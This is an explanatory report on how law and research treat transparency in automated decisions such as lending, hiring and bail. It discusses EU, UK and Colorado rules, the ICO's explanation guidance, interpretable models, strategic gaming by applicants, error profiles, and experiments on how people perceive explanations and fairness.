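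Legislators disagreed over how strict the rule should be. In January 2026 the EU's data protection authorities recommended keeping the test of strict necessity, according to the National Law Review. Digital Watch's *EU reaches provisional deal on targeted AI Act changes* reported that the provisional deal in May restored that test. The new article also extends the permission to organisations that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of other AI, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, a summary written before final adoption. A bank that bought its credit model could then test it on its own customers instead of relying on the vendor's results.

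The amount of data that is strictly necessary depends partly on statistics. If the lender knows the ethnicity of only 50 applicants from each group, its estimate of the 20-point gap has a margin of error of about 19 points either way, at 95% confidence. With 1,000 from each group, the margin falls to about 4 points. A provider looking for small gaps therefore has a reason to collect sensitive data on many more people than a provider looking for large gaps. The article does not specify how small a gap is worth finding.

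Synthetic data are a limited substitute for data on real people. Invented applicants show how a model treats ethnic groups only if they reproduce the real link between address and ethnicity, and someone must first measure that link among real people.

Correcting the bias can bring back the restriction in Article 22(4) of the GDPR. Suppose the address is the only source of the gap. If the lender drops it and makes the same number of loans, it will approve about 62% of each group without using data on ethnicity in its decisions. If it keeps the address and sets a lower cut-off for group B, it needs to know every applicant's ethnicity when it decides. Article 22(4) would then apply to a fully automated system, and different cut-offs for different groups could themselves be discriminatory. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the AI Act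 leaves the GDPR in place apart from a few provisions such as Article 4a. That article does not generally permit deciding people's cases by ethnicity.

This makes it important to rate the features a model uses in its decisions separately from the data an institution holds for testing. A grid that combined the two would give a lender that checks for discrimination a worse rating than one that doesn't.

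### Colorado's consequential decisions

In 2024 Colorado passed the first comprehensive state AI law in the United States. It was modelled on the EU's graded approach to risk, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), and covered high-risk systems that were a "substantial factor" in "consequential decisions" in areas such as jobs, housing, medical care and financial services. The law never took effect. On 14 May 2026 the governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. A lawsuit by x.AI, Elon Musk's company, could delay the replacement, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (May 2026).

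Colorado's new law covers automated tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions. Organisations must notify people when they use such tools. After an adverse outcome, an employer has 30 days to describe the tool's role in the decision and make other disclosures, according to CFO Dive. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. If each missing notice counts as a violation, an employer that failed to notify 500 rejected candidates could owe up to $10 million.

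Legislators dropped the annual impact assessments and the general duty of care. They also removed the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). That duty was the closest the old law came to regulating feature sensitivity, because it gave companies a reason to ask what their inputs revealed about protected groups. Ordinary anti-discrimination law still applies, but rejected candidates who rely on it normally have to find the evidence themselves. The Colorado Privacy Act requires consent for the use of sensitive data but does not cover job applicants.

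The table compares the rules for four uses of software, three of them in hiring.

| Use | GDPR, Article 22 | UK, Articles 22A to 22D | AI Act, Article 86 | Colorado, SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone rejects a candidate on her work history | Ban, with three exceptions | Allowed, with safeguards | Explanation on request | Notice, and an account of the tool's role |
| Software alone rejects a candidate partly on health data | Ban, with two narrower exceptions | Ban, with similar exceptions | Explanation on request | Notice, and an account of the tool's role |
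| A recruiter rejects a candidate after properly considering a software ranking | Not covered | Not covered | Explanation on request | Notice, and an account of the tool's role, if the ranking materially influenced her |
| Software suggests a film based on sexual orientation | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

A company that hires in both Colorado and the EU could change its obligations under Article 22 by removing health data or by having a recruiter properly review each case. Removing the health data would not change its duties under Colorado's SB 26-189, and the recruiter's review would change them only if the software no longer materially influenced the outcome.

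## Kinds of transparency, and how a rating is used to choose among them

An institution that has rated a decision still has to choose what to disclose and to whom. Information that helps an auditor may be useless to a rejected applicant, and information that helps the applicant may also help people game the system.

### What an institution can disclose

The invented credit scorecard shows the main options. The applicant scored 201 and needed 210. Suppose she owns neither real estate nor a car.

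| What the bank discloses | What that means in her case | What people can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| The use of a model | Software scored her application | She can ask for a person to look again |
| The features | Sex, property, earlier credit approvals and the other questions | She can check her answers, and the public can object to the use of sex |
| The weights | The points for every answer, and the threshold of 210 | An auditor can recalculate any score |
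| The reasons for one decision | She fell nine points short, and having no assets cost her 11 | She can judge whether the reasoning is sound |
| What would change the decision | With real estate she would have scored 212 | She can decide whether to try for that |
| Error rates by group | How many women and men the bank refused who would have repaid | Auditors and the public can look for unequal treatment |

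Anyone who has the points table can work out the reasons for a decision and what would change it. With a car, for example, the applicant would have scored 208 and still missed the threshold. But the table doesn't give the error rates, which depend on how borrowers behave. A bank could therefore publish its whole model without showing whether it wrongly refuses women more often than men. It could also publish the error rates and keep the model secret.

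Who receives the information matters as much as what it contains. A judge or loan officer who uses a score needs to know what it leaves out. Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* states that COMPAS does not consider the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. Auditors need enough detail to test the system themselves. If only the developer sees the information, little may come of it. O'Shaughnessy's *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (2023) reports the objection that the developer then supplies the evidence, judges it and decides what to do about it, and nobody outside the company can force a change.

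### The Information Commissioner's method

The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) has the most detailed official method for using a rating to choose a kind of transparency. It published the method as guidance in May 2020 with the Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute for AI (Hackston, 2021, *Reflecting on the first year of the ‘Explaining decisions made with AI’*). The guidance describes good practice and has no statutory force. The ICO put it under review after the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025.

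The ICO's *What goes into an explanation?* distinguishes six types of explanation:

- **Rationale:** the reasons for the decision, in plain language
- **Responsibility:** who developed and runs the system, and whom to ask for a human review
- **Data:** what information the institution used, and how
- **Fairness:** what it did to avoid bias, and whether it treated this person equitably
- **Safety and performance:** what it did to make the system accurate, reliable and secure
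- **Impact:** how it considered and monitors the effects on individuals and society

Most types of explanation have one part about how the institution built and governs the system and another about the result in a particular case. For example, a bank's fairness explanation could describe its tests for bias and show a woman how the bank treated men with similar finances.

The ICO's *Select priority explanations by considering the domain, use case and impact* sets out the choice in four steps. The institution should take them before it designs or buys the system:

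1. Prepare the rationale and responsibility explanations, whatever the system does.
2. Consider the domain, including any standards for explanations that already apply there.
3. Consider the possible impact on the person, which affects both the types of explanation and how much detail each needs.
4. Make the other relevant types available, and document the reasons for the choice.

The ICO says that software that sorts patients in a critical care unit needs far more explanation than software that sorts complaints for a luxury retailer. In another of its examples, a tool that filters job applications might learn that men from all-male schools often reach senior posts, and then mark down women. The employer should prepare the rationale and responsibility explanations and add a fairness explanation, because a rejected candidate will want to know whether she faced discrimination. Impact and data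 explanations might help too. For software that looks for cancer in scans, the ICO gives priority to explaining safety and performance, since the main danger is a wrong diagnosis.

Impact in this method is much like stakes. The ICO's scale runs from matters of life and death, through liberty and legal status, to being sent to a particular ticket counter at an airport. The method also covers some cases that a rating of stakes alone would miss. For example, advertising has a low impact on each viewer, but the ICO wants more explanation of fairness if a company shows advertisements for leadership jobs mainly to men.

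The match with feature sensitivity is looser. In *What are the contextual factors?*, the ICO separates biological and physical data from social data about behaviour and demographics. It expects people to question the fairness of social data, so it recommends the data and fairness explanations for decisions that use it. It expects fewer disputes when a result rests on something fixed, such as a person's genes, and suggests that people may then mainly want to know what the result means and whether it is reliable.

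That is plausible for a medical diagnosis, where genetic data are relevant, but it is a poor guide elsewhere. European law treats genetic data as special category data, and a job applicant rejected because of her genes has more reason to object because she cannot change them. Respondents to the COMPAS survey tended to find a feature fairer if people had control over it. An institution would do better to ask first how objectionable a feature is in the decision at hand, and only then whether the person can change it.

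The method also narrows the choice less than it seems to. In the recruitment example, the employer ends up with up to five of the six types of explanation, so the rating mostly determines which come first. The ICO admits that the choice "is not an exact science" and that some people will want explanations that an institution has not prioritised. The institution makes the choice itself, and its documentation shows only that it had a reason for it.

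### Whether high stakes require interpretable models

The ICO accepts supplementary tools that extract parts of a model's workings when the model is too complex to follow. Rudin argued in 2018 that when the stakes are high, institutions should use an interpretable model from the start instead of relying on such tools.

Her main argument is that a post hoc explanation cannot match the original model completely. If it did, the institution could use it as the model and discard the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong for one person in ten, and nobody can tell which one. Even an explanation that predicts the same outputs may give the wrong reasons. For example, most models that predict reoffending use age and criminal history, which are correlated with race, but not race itself. A separate method could therefore match most of their outputs while wrongly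 attributing them to the defendant's race.

Complicated models also make data-entry errors more likely. Rudin notes that COMPAS has more than 130 inputs, which staff type in. If they make an error in 1% of entries, about 73% of questionnaires with 130 entries will contain at least one error, compared with about 3% of those with three entries.

Her alternative is a method called CORELS, which searches for the best short list of rules. It minimises

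share of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

where λ is the price of an extra rule. If λ is 0.01, the method adds a rule only if this cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point. On data from Broward County, Florida, it produced three rules. They predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anybody with more than three. Everyone else gets a prediction of no arrest. The rules had error rates similar to those of COMPAS.

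COMPAS is a black box because its owner keeps it secret, not because it is complicated. Experts designed it without standard machine learning, and Rudin thinks people could interpret it if they could see it. Matching COMPAS therefore does not show that a short list of rules can match the best complex model. For evidence of that, she relies on other studies of reoffending, which found simple and complex methods about equally accurate, and on her own work. When she helped to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Her team gained more by using interpretable models to find errors in the data.

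An interpretable model can also use objectionable features. The three rules use sex and age, so they predict arrest for a 19-year-old man with no record but not for a woman of the same age and record. But anyone reading the rules can see this, and a court can decide whether to accept it.

Rudin proposed two possible mandates. The stricter one would forbid black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate interpretable model existed. The weaker one would require any organisation that introduced a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods were on the same task. The weaker mandate would place little burden on organisations and would provide the evidence needed to apply the stricter one.

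The most serious reply is that an interpretable model may be less accurate. If a lender with 50,000 applicants a year finds that its interpretable model is one percentage point less accurate, it would make 500 more wrong decisions a year, which is a lot to accept for a clearer explanation of the others. Rudin's claim is strongest for data in tables with meaningful columns, such as income or number of arrests. It is weaker for free text, because large language models can now read and assess an essay and a points table cannot. Her stricter mandate would allow for this, because it bans a black box only if an interpretable model does equally well. O'Shaughnessy's 2023 review still lists lost accuracy as a possible drawback of explainability, so an institution should measure the gap on its own data before assuming that there is none.

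A second reply is that post hoc explanations may be good enough for some audiences. O'Shaughnessy reports that data scientists often use several explanation methods, find that they disagree and have no reliable way to choose between them. Any single method is therefore a weak basis for telling an applicant why she did not get a loan. In 2022 the US consumer finance regulator warned lenders that explanations from approximate models might not be as accurate as credit law requires, although some analysts think many post hoc methods comply. A bank's own reviewers can make better use of imperfect methods, because they can run several, compare them with other tests and treat each result as a clue.

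Another objection is that a company charging for each prediction could lose its income if customers could copy three rules for free. Rudin suggests paying developers a lump sum and releasing the model to the public. She accepts that a broad mandate could discourage firms from building useful systems, and that interpretable models take more expertise and computation to build.

### When publishing a rule helps or hurts

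Institutions often defend secrecy by arguing that disclosure would let people game the system. In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) distinguish gaming from two responses that society should welcome. A job applicant who lies about her experience is gaming the system. If she removes signs of her sex from her CV because the software wrongly marks women down, she is correcting an error. If she takes a course that the job requires, she is improving her qualifications.

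They argue that disclosure creates a serious risk of gaming only if four conditions hold:

- The features are a loose enough stand-in for what the decision is meant to measure.
- People can change the features that the institution discloses.
- The change costs them less than they gain from it.
- The change improves their score but does not make them more deserving.

Nobody can game their age or past convictions, so an institution can disclose that it uses them. Whether people can game a feature also depends on how it is defined. A charity that wants committed staff might look for ten hours of volunteering, which anybody can do to impress an employer. If it looked for ten hours a week over five years, few uncommitted people would do it.

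*Algorithmic Transparency With Strategic Users* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) shows that a firm can gain from publishing its rule even when applicants game part of it. In the paper's model, a firm pays a fixed wage and wants to hire talented people, whom it cannot identify directly. It uses one causal feature, education, which makes people more productive, and one feature that is only correlated with talent, such as wearing glasses. Studying takes effort, though less for talented people, while putting on glasses takes almost none.

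These numbers are invented but satisfy the model's assumptions. Of 100 applicants, 50 are talented. Without education, a talented employee produces 1.6 units of value and a less talented one produces nothing. Education adds 0.5 to either. The wage is 1. Forty of the talented applicants wear glasses, and so do ten of the others.

If the rule is secret and nobody studies, the firm hires the 50 people with glasses. It gains 40 × 1.6 = 64 in output and pays 50 in wages, so it earns 14. If it publishes the rule, everybody puts on glasses, and the feature becomes useless. If studying also costs more than the wage is worth, even for talented people, nobody studies. Hiring all 100 applicants would then bring in 80 and cost 100, so the firm hires nobody and earns nothing instead of 14.

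Now suppose that studying costs a talented applicant 0.5 and a less talented one 1.2. Under the secret rule, a talented applicant already has an 80% chance of having glasses. Studying could raise her expected wage by at most 0.2, so she doesn't study. Once the firm publishes the rule, glasses no longer set her apart and she can get the job only by studying, so she pays 0.5 to earn 1. Less talented applicants don't study, because it would cost them more than the wage of 1. The firm hires exactly the 50 talented people, who now produce 2.1 each, and earns 55.

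| Who studies under the secret rule | Who studies under the published rule | Firm earns if secret | Firm earns if published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Nobody | 14 | 0 |
| Nobody | Only the talented | 14 | 55 |
| Nobody | Everybody | 14 | 30 |
| Only the talented | Only the talented | 55 | 55 |
| Everybody | Everybody | 39 | 30 |

Publishing never helps the firm if people study just as much as before, because the firm loses the information in the glasses and gets nothing in return. It can help if it makes more people study. With these numbers, if everybody starts studying, the firm gains only if education adds more than 0.34 to each person's output.

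The firm can gain at the applicants' expense. In the second row of the table, the expected wage less the cost of studying falls from 0.8 to 0.5 for a talented applicant and from 0.2 to zero for a less talented one. Wang and colleagues find that the firm and the applicants usually want opposite things, although under some conditions both prefer a published rule. This complicates the usual view that transparency protects the decision subject at the institution's expense.

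The model makes the strong assumptions that nobody can fake an education, that applicants know exactly how much effort studying will take, and that each feature is either purely causal or purely correlational. In a credit score, paying off a debt resembles education, and waiting a few months before the next application resembles putting on glasses. Many other features, such as keeping an old account open, fall in between.

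Secrecy also works less well when an institution makes the same kind of decision year after year. Applicants who cannot see this year's rule can still guess it from earlier ones, as students do when universities publish past admission cut-offs. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, assume that applicants respond to a weighted average of past rules, with older rules counting for less. They compare the most mistakes an institution could make in that case with the most it could make if it revealed each rule in advance.

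Hiding the rule can multiply this worst case by 1/(1 − γ), where γ measures how long applicants' memory is. If γ is 0.9, each year counts for nine-tenths as much as the year after it, and the multiple is 10. In other circumstances the multiple is the number of kinds of applicant who could make themselves look the same on paper. This happens partly because applicants waste effort when they can't see the rule. In the standard model, people who see that they cannot meet a published rule leave their features alone, so the institution sees them as they are. People who are guessing may change their features for no benefit, which makes it harder for the institution to learn from them.

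These are worst cases, not averages. They also assume that some fixed rule would classify everyone correctly after people had responded to it, and few lenders or universities could claim that such a rule exists. The result undermines the assumption that secrecy is the safe option, but it does not show that secrecy usually backfires.

An institution can also disclose part of a rule. *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (Hikri and Rosenfeld, 2026) studies firms that announce several possible rules, only one of which they use. In the paper's example, a firm tells candidates that its coding interview will test either problem-solving or the fundamentals of algorithms, but not which. Candidates who are good at both can pass either test. Those who are good at only one have to prepare for the other, and may find that too much work.

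They find that partial disclosure is generally best. Some vagueness deters people who would otherwise game the rule, but too much also deters qualified people from making a useful effort. In some settings a vague rule is more accurate than any rule of the same simple type would be if nobody changed their features.

Vague disclosure can make applicants do more than the actual rule requires. If the bank with the scorecard stated only that its threshold was between 205 and 220, the applicant with 201 points would have to gain 19 points instead of nine to be sure of a loan. Hikri and Rosenfeld therefore give a regulator the power to limit how many rules a firm may announce, or how much they may differ. Their model also assumes that people prepare for the worst possible rule, but someone willing to take a risk would prepare for only one interview.

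### What an explanation can give away

Transparency can also expose personal information. If a loan officer reads that an applicant's score fell because of payments to a fertility clinic, the officer learns something about her health that she may never have told the bank. The reason may be accurate and useful to the applicant, but she would not want the bank to send it to a broker or a joint account holder.

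A published points table creates a less obvious risk, because anyone who knows a person's total and all but one of her answers can work out the missing answer. Suppose a broker knows that an applicant scored 201 and that her answers to every question except the one about property add up to 164. The missing answer must be worth 37 points, which the table gives to applicants with no assets. If the missing answer were about health, the same calculation would reveal special category data.

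Explanations can reveal facts about other people. A defendant who learns that his friends' arrests raised his risk score may discover an arrest he did not know about. A bank that justifies a refusal by describing similar customers who defaulted may make one of them recognisable. Figures reported by group, such as error rates, can also reveal facts about individuals when the groups are small. If an employer reports that it rejected all three of its disabled applicants, a colleague who knows that a particular disabled person applied can infer that they were rejected.

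The ICO advises institutions to consider other people's data in a data protection impact assessment, a formal review of privacy risks, and then to justify and document their choices about how much detail to give, according to Out-Law News, which the law firm Pinsent Masons publishes. The guidance does not require them to disclose source code. An institution can protect the subject's own data mainly by choosing who sees what. In a loan decision, the applicant can receive the full reasons, the loan officer only what he needs for the decision, and the public only totals for groups large enough to hide individuals. A bank that reveals less to everybody also protects privacy, but it gives less explanation to the person who needs it most.

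### Secrecy that serves the institution

Preventing gaming and protecting privacy are sometimes good reasons for secrecy, but they can also be excuses for it. Cofone and Strandburg analyse this problem with agency theory, which Krafft and colleagues also used for their grid. In Cofone and Strandburg's account, courts, lenders and employers act partly on the public's behalf when they decide about people, but their interests can differ from the public's. Secrecy lets them hide bias, or the fact that they spent too little on getting decisions right.

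An institution can also have its own reasons to refuse people. A benefits agency that has to serve everyone it approves saves work by rejecting applicants. If it publishes its rule, more eligible people will learn how to qualify, and the agency may call this gaming.

The paper also questions the case for trade secrets. The usual justification is that secrecy lets a company recover what it spent on an invention before rivals copy it. This justification does not apply when a public body builds its own system, because taxpayers have already paid for it. It is weak when a government orders a custom system, because the contract can cover the cost. It is stronger for a product that a company develops at its own expense and sells to many customers.

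New York City officials have used both arguments to keep details of the school admissions lottery from parents. The lottery combines priority rules with random numbers. Parents might conceivably game the priority rules but not the random numbers, so concern about gaming could justify hiding at most part of the process.

Cofone and Strandburg propose using a system's errors to decide when to look further. They define errors from the subject's point of view, so a false positive gives a benefit to somebody who does not deserve it, and a false negative denies it to somebody who does. Jailing a defendant who would have returned to court is therefore a false negative. An error profile shows how common each error is, overall and in each group.

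The profile reveals nothing that an applicant could game or a rival could copy, so the proposal would require every institution that makes socially important decisions to publish it, along with the share of each group that gets each outcome. If the pattern looked suspicious, the institution would have to justify it. If it could not, regulators or courts could require it to disclose more.

| Error profile | Is gaming a good reason for secrecy? | Is trade secrecy? | Further disclosure |
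|---|---|---|---|
| Few errors of either kind in any group | Rarely, because accurate rules are hard to game | Most plausible here | Usually full if no commercial interest is at stake, otherwise limited |
| Many errors of both kinds | No, because approvals and refusals are already unreliable | No, because there is little worth protecting | Extensive, including to the public and to competitors |
| Moderate errors, balanced between kinds and groups | Sometimes | Sometimes | Details that nobody can game go to the public, and the rest to an overseer |
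| Moderate errors, mostly of one kind or in one group | Usually less important than finding the cause | Usually less important than finding the cause | The institution must justify the pattern or reveal more |

An overall error rate can hide a serious problem for one group. Cofone and Strandburg describe a system that is 97% accurate for one group and 65% accurate for another. If about 22% of applicants belong to the second group, the overall error rate is about 10%.

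A system can be justified in making one kind of error more often than another. Refusing food stamps to a hungry family does more harm than giving them to one that could manage without, so a good system would make more false positives than false negatives. The opposite pattern would need an explanation. The error profile can also weaken an agency's case for secrecy, because an agency that already tolerates many undeserved approvals is not very believable when it claims that secrecy is essential to prevent more.

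Further disclosure can be limited to independent auditors, an expert government agency or a court, so that applicants and competitors do not see the details. Unions and public interest groups could play a similar role. Any of these can have conflicts of interest. For example, an auditor may depend on fees from the company it examines, and a government agency may be too lenient with another part of government. Cofone and Strandburg therefore prefer expert agencies for overseeing private firms, and suggest that representatives of a group might owe it a legal duty of loyalty.

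The scheme's weakest point is measuring errors. A lender can only infer whether refused applicants would have repaid, and a court never finds out whether a jailed defendant would have returned. The errors that hurt decision subjects most are therefore the hardest to count. Cofone and Strandburg reply that institutions can estimate them, for example by reviewing a sample of cases more carefully, and that an institution with no estimate should not be using the system. They add that the outcomes for each group are visible anyway. But unequal outcomes can have causes other than error, such as differences in income, so they justify further investigation but don't prove bias.

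### Decision quality beside stakes and sensitivity

Cofone and Strandburg's test depends on both ratings. They apply it to decisions that matter to society, so someone has to judge the stakes. Regulators do not need to investigate a film service, for example, even if 40% of its suggestions are wrong. Someone must also choose which groups to compare, which draws on the same concerns as feature sensitivity because the groups that matter most are usually those that discrimination law protects.

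An institution can rate stakes and sensitivity before it has made any decisions, but it needs the test to show whether the system works. Two lenders could use the same features for the same kind of mortgage and get the same ratings, even if one wrongly refuses far more people. That lender's error profile is a reason to demand more from it and to take its claims about secrecy less seriously.

On some questions, though, accuracy and the two ratings lead to different conclusions. Rudin's three rules and COMPAS have similar error rates in Broward County, so they score about the same on a test of decision quality. But the rules use sex, a protected characteristic, while the COMPAS questionnaire asks about school grades and friends' arrests, which most respondents to the survey about COMPAS thought unfair. Defendants have reason to want to know which features a court uses, however accurate the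 tool is.

High stakes create a similar conflict. Cofone and Strandburg see little social value in helping people to correct the errors of a highly accurate system, because it makes so few. But a lender that is 98% accurate still makes 1,000 wrong decisions on 50,000 applications. As with added risk, a good overall record does not reduce what the lender owes a wrongly refused applicant, who needs the reasons for her own refusal to find the mistake. An error profile can help to decide how much of the model to publish or show to auditors, but it does not justify withholding the reasons for a serious decision from the person it affects.

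## Experiments on stakes, sensitive features and transparency

The ICO's method assumes that people want more explanation when a decision is more serious, and that disclosing how a system uses features helps them notice and correct unfair treatment. Researchers have tested both ideas, mostly by asking members of the public to respond to short descriptions of decisions. When more is at stake, people want explanations more, but they are also readier to give them up for accuracy. Explanations that reveal a sensitive feature usually make a system look less fair, but they don't reliably make its decisions fairer.

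### Stakes and the demand for explanations

*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 people in the United States and Britain. In the first, 170 people read about 20 real uses of AI and rated from 1 to 5 how important it was that someone could explain the system's decisions in non-technical terms, even if the system was accurate. The median rating was 5 for reviewing parole, 3 for reporting political news and 2 for organising pictures. Ratings did not differ significantly between software that decided and software that only advised a person, although Article 22 of the GDPR depends on that distinction.

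Two more studies repeated the comparison with samples that matched the population by age, race and gender. Because parole and photo albums differ in many ways besides their stakes, the researchers also ran an experiment with five decisions, including hiring and allocating vaccines. Each participant saw every decision in four versions, combining high or low stakes with a scarce or plentiful resource. The table gives the effect of high stakes in each study, where d is the difference measured in standard deviations.

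| What participants judged | Participants | Effect of high stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Importance of explanations, across 20 uses | 258 Americans | 1.49 points higher than for low stakes |
| The same | 246 Britons | 1.52 points higher |
| Importance of explanations, for versions of the same decision | 84 Americans | 0.85 points higher (d = 0.33) |
| Explanations or accuracy, when each person saw every version | 112 Americans | Shift towards accuracy (d = 0.12) |
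| Explanations or accuracy, when each person saw one level of stakes | 1,344 Americans | Shift towards accuracy (d = 0.06) |

Participants also rated explanations 0.49 points more important when the resource was scarce, whatever the stakes. A rating of stakes captures scarcity only partly, through the question of whether the person can go elsewhere. A grid that gives one employer's CV screening moderate stakes may therefore underestimate how much candidates want an explanation, because jobs are scarce. Nussberger and colleagues also describe a Covid-19 vaccine programme that put administrators ahead of frontline health workers. The officials responsible blamed a "very complex algorithm", but it was a fairly simple set of hand-written rules.

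In the last two studies in the table, participants used a slider to choose between a system that was completely accurate but not at all explainable and one that was completely explainable but not at all accurate. On average they leaned towards accuracy, by about a quarter of a standard deviation from the midpoint, and slightly further when the stakes were high.

These findings are consistent, because someone facing a serious decision has more reason to want both a correct result and an explanation. The ends of the slider are also unrealistic, since nobody would want a bail tool that is always wrong, however clear its reasoning. The researchers add that they defined accuracy as making fewer mistakes, which may have made it more attractive. A regulator considering Rudin's proposed ban on some black boxes would need to know whether people would give up one percentage point of accuracy for an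 interpretable model, and the slider cannot measure that.

Another study suggests that people want explanations even from accurate systems. It asked 261 people about systems that were right between 60% and 90% of the time. They rated explanations slightly less important as accuracy rose, but the average rating was at least 3.72 out of 5 at every level.

Stakes appear to matter less when people judge whether a process is fair. Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, asked 267 people to read about Kim, an invented applicant whose loan a bank refuses. Kim wanted the money for a house in the high-stakes version and for a holiday in the low-stakes one. The descriptions also varied in three other ways:

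- The bank either listed the features only, or also gave their weights and what would have changed the decision.
- Software decided alone, or a bank employee checked cases in which it had low confidence.
- Kim could not contest the decision, could object and add information, or could ask a different person to decide again.

Explanations improved people's ratings of the information Kim received, and the right to contest the decision improved their ratings of the procedure. The researchers found no evidence that the stakes or the employee's check affected either rating. An exploratory analysis suggested that the check may make a process seem less consistent and more biased.

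The lack of a detected effect of stakes is weak evidence that there is none, because the sample was small for the design. About 11 people read each of the 24 versions. Even a comparison of the two loans, with about 133 people each, would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least a third of a standard deviation. Participants may also have seen any refused loan as serious, and the researchers note that people generally regard loan decisions as high-stakes. But Meyer and colleagues also found no evidence that high stakes worsened the effect of learning about model multiplicity on perceived fairness, so stakes plausibly affect what people want to know more than what they consider fair.

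Yurrita and colleagues also ran a preliminary study with 58 people on what kind of explanation would help Kim. The most popular, chosen by 43%, showed both how each feature influenced the decision and what would have changed it. When asked what they would contest, 28 of the 58 mentioned the features or their weights, and only 10 mentioned the use of AI itself. Institutions that disclose only that they use a model therefore leave out what many people would want to contest.

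### When the stakes are the decision maker's own

Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, studied the people who make decisions rather than those who face them. Participants acted as loan officers for a private American lender and helped decide on real $10,000 loans. They chose between two unemployed borrowers, one whom an AI rated low-risk and one it rated high-risk. Chan planned to recruit 2,500 people, according to the trial's registration, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (2025).

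This experiment varied the stakes for the loan officer, through pay, but not for the borrower. According to *Preference for explainable AI*, Altiorem's online summary of the paper, some participants received a fixed bonus of $0.50 and others received $1 if the loan was repaid. Before deciding, many participants could choose whether to see the AI's prediction and whether to see an explanation of it.

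In Chan's lending experiment, described in the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, about 80% of participants chose to see the prediction, but only about 45% chose to see the explanation. Participants whose bonus depended on repayment were more likely than the others to look at the prediction, but 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanation. This difference in avoidance was about 10 points when Chan drew attention to the chance of checking for unfairness, and it almost disappeared when arbitrary details replaced the borrowers' race and gender. Participants were therefore not avoiding extra reading, and seem to have preferred not to learn that the profitable choice was also discriminatory.

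Other participants could pay to reduce a loan officer's bonus. They penalized officers who had a stake in repayment and accepted biased recommendations by an average of 13.3% of earnings. The penalties were 51% higher for officers who had chosen not to find out whether race and gender had affected the prediction.

A second experiment identified a more innocent reason for ignoring explanations. Participants had to predict whether a borrower repaid, and could pay to learn whether a two-year gap in employment had caused the AI's "high risk" label. They were then told for free that the borrower had spent those years studying full-time for a professional certificate. This made the explanation more valuable, because participants could now discount the label if they learned that the gap had caused it. Yet the amount they would pay fell by 25.6%. It rose by 23.7% only after Chan guided them through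 the reasoning.

These results suggest a risk in the ICO's approach of making some explanations available without giving them priority. If a bank puts explanations behind an optional button, loan officers paid by results may be the least likely to press it. The bank would do better to show explanations by default, or to send them to an auditor and the applicant as well.

### Perceived fairness and fair decisions

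Perceived fairness is how fair people think a system or decision is. In these experiments, actual fairness is a measurable property of the decisions, such as whether errors are as common for women as for men. Either can change without the other, so a higher fairness rating in a survey may not be evidence that the system treats people more fairly.

In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, 2024), participants read short biographies and predicted whether each person was a professor or a teacher, with advice from an AI. Some participants saw the words that most influenced an AI relying on gendered words, others saw the words that most influenced an AI relying on job-relevant words, and a comparison group saw no explanation. Both AIs gave the same advice, and their errors followed gender stereotypes, tending to label men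 as professors and women as teachers.

Participants rated the system as less fair when the explanation highlighted gendered words, and those who thought it unfair rejected its advice more often. But they were no better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice, and no group made significantly more accurate predictions than another. Highlighting gendered words led people to reject advice that matched the stereotype, whether or not it was correct, which narrowed the gap in errors between men and women. Highlighting job-related words led people to accept stereotyped advice, which widened the gap.

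An invented example shows how the gap can change while accuracy does not. Suppose there are 100 each of female professors, female teachers, male professors and male teachers. The AI misclassifies 30 female professors as teachers and 30 male teachers as professors, and makes 10 errors in each of the other two groups. Readers cannot tell which advice is wrong, so they reject right and wrong advice at the same rate.

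| Explanation | Advice that readers reject | Female professors labelled teachers | Male professors labelled teachers | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% of all advice | 34% | 18% | 74% |
| Gendered words | 20% of advice that fits the stereotype | 24% | 28% | 74% |
| Job-related words | 20% of advice that contradicts the stereotype | 44% | 8% | 74% |

In the second row, the AI has labelled 120 women as teachers, 30 of them wrongly. Rejecting a fifth of these labels corrects six professors but mislabels 18 teachers. The error rates for male and female professors become more equal because readers correct some errors about female professors while adding errors about female teachers. Some might still prefer this result because it spreads errors more evenly, but it doesn't support the claim that explanations help people find mistakes.

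The experiment also shows that an explanation can reassure people for the wrong reason. The two AIs gave identical advice, so a developer who replaced gendered words in the explanation with job-related ones would have made the system look fairer without changing its advice.

Proxies make this problem harder to see. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024) asked people to predict whether borrowers on a small-loans website would repay on time. They added invented details to real loan records and trained an AI to be biased against women. Participants saw either each applicant's gender or the applicant's university, which was a proxy for gender if it was a women's college. In each set of ten applicants, the AI predicted on-time repayment for two of the five women and three of the five men. The women's rate was two-thirds of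 the men's, below the 80% minimum the researchers treated as acceptable.

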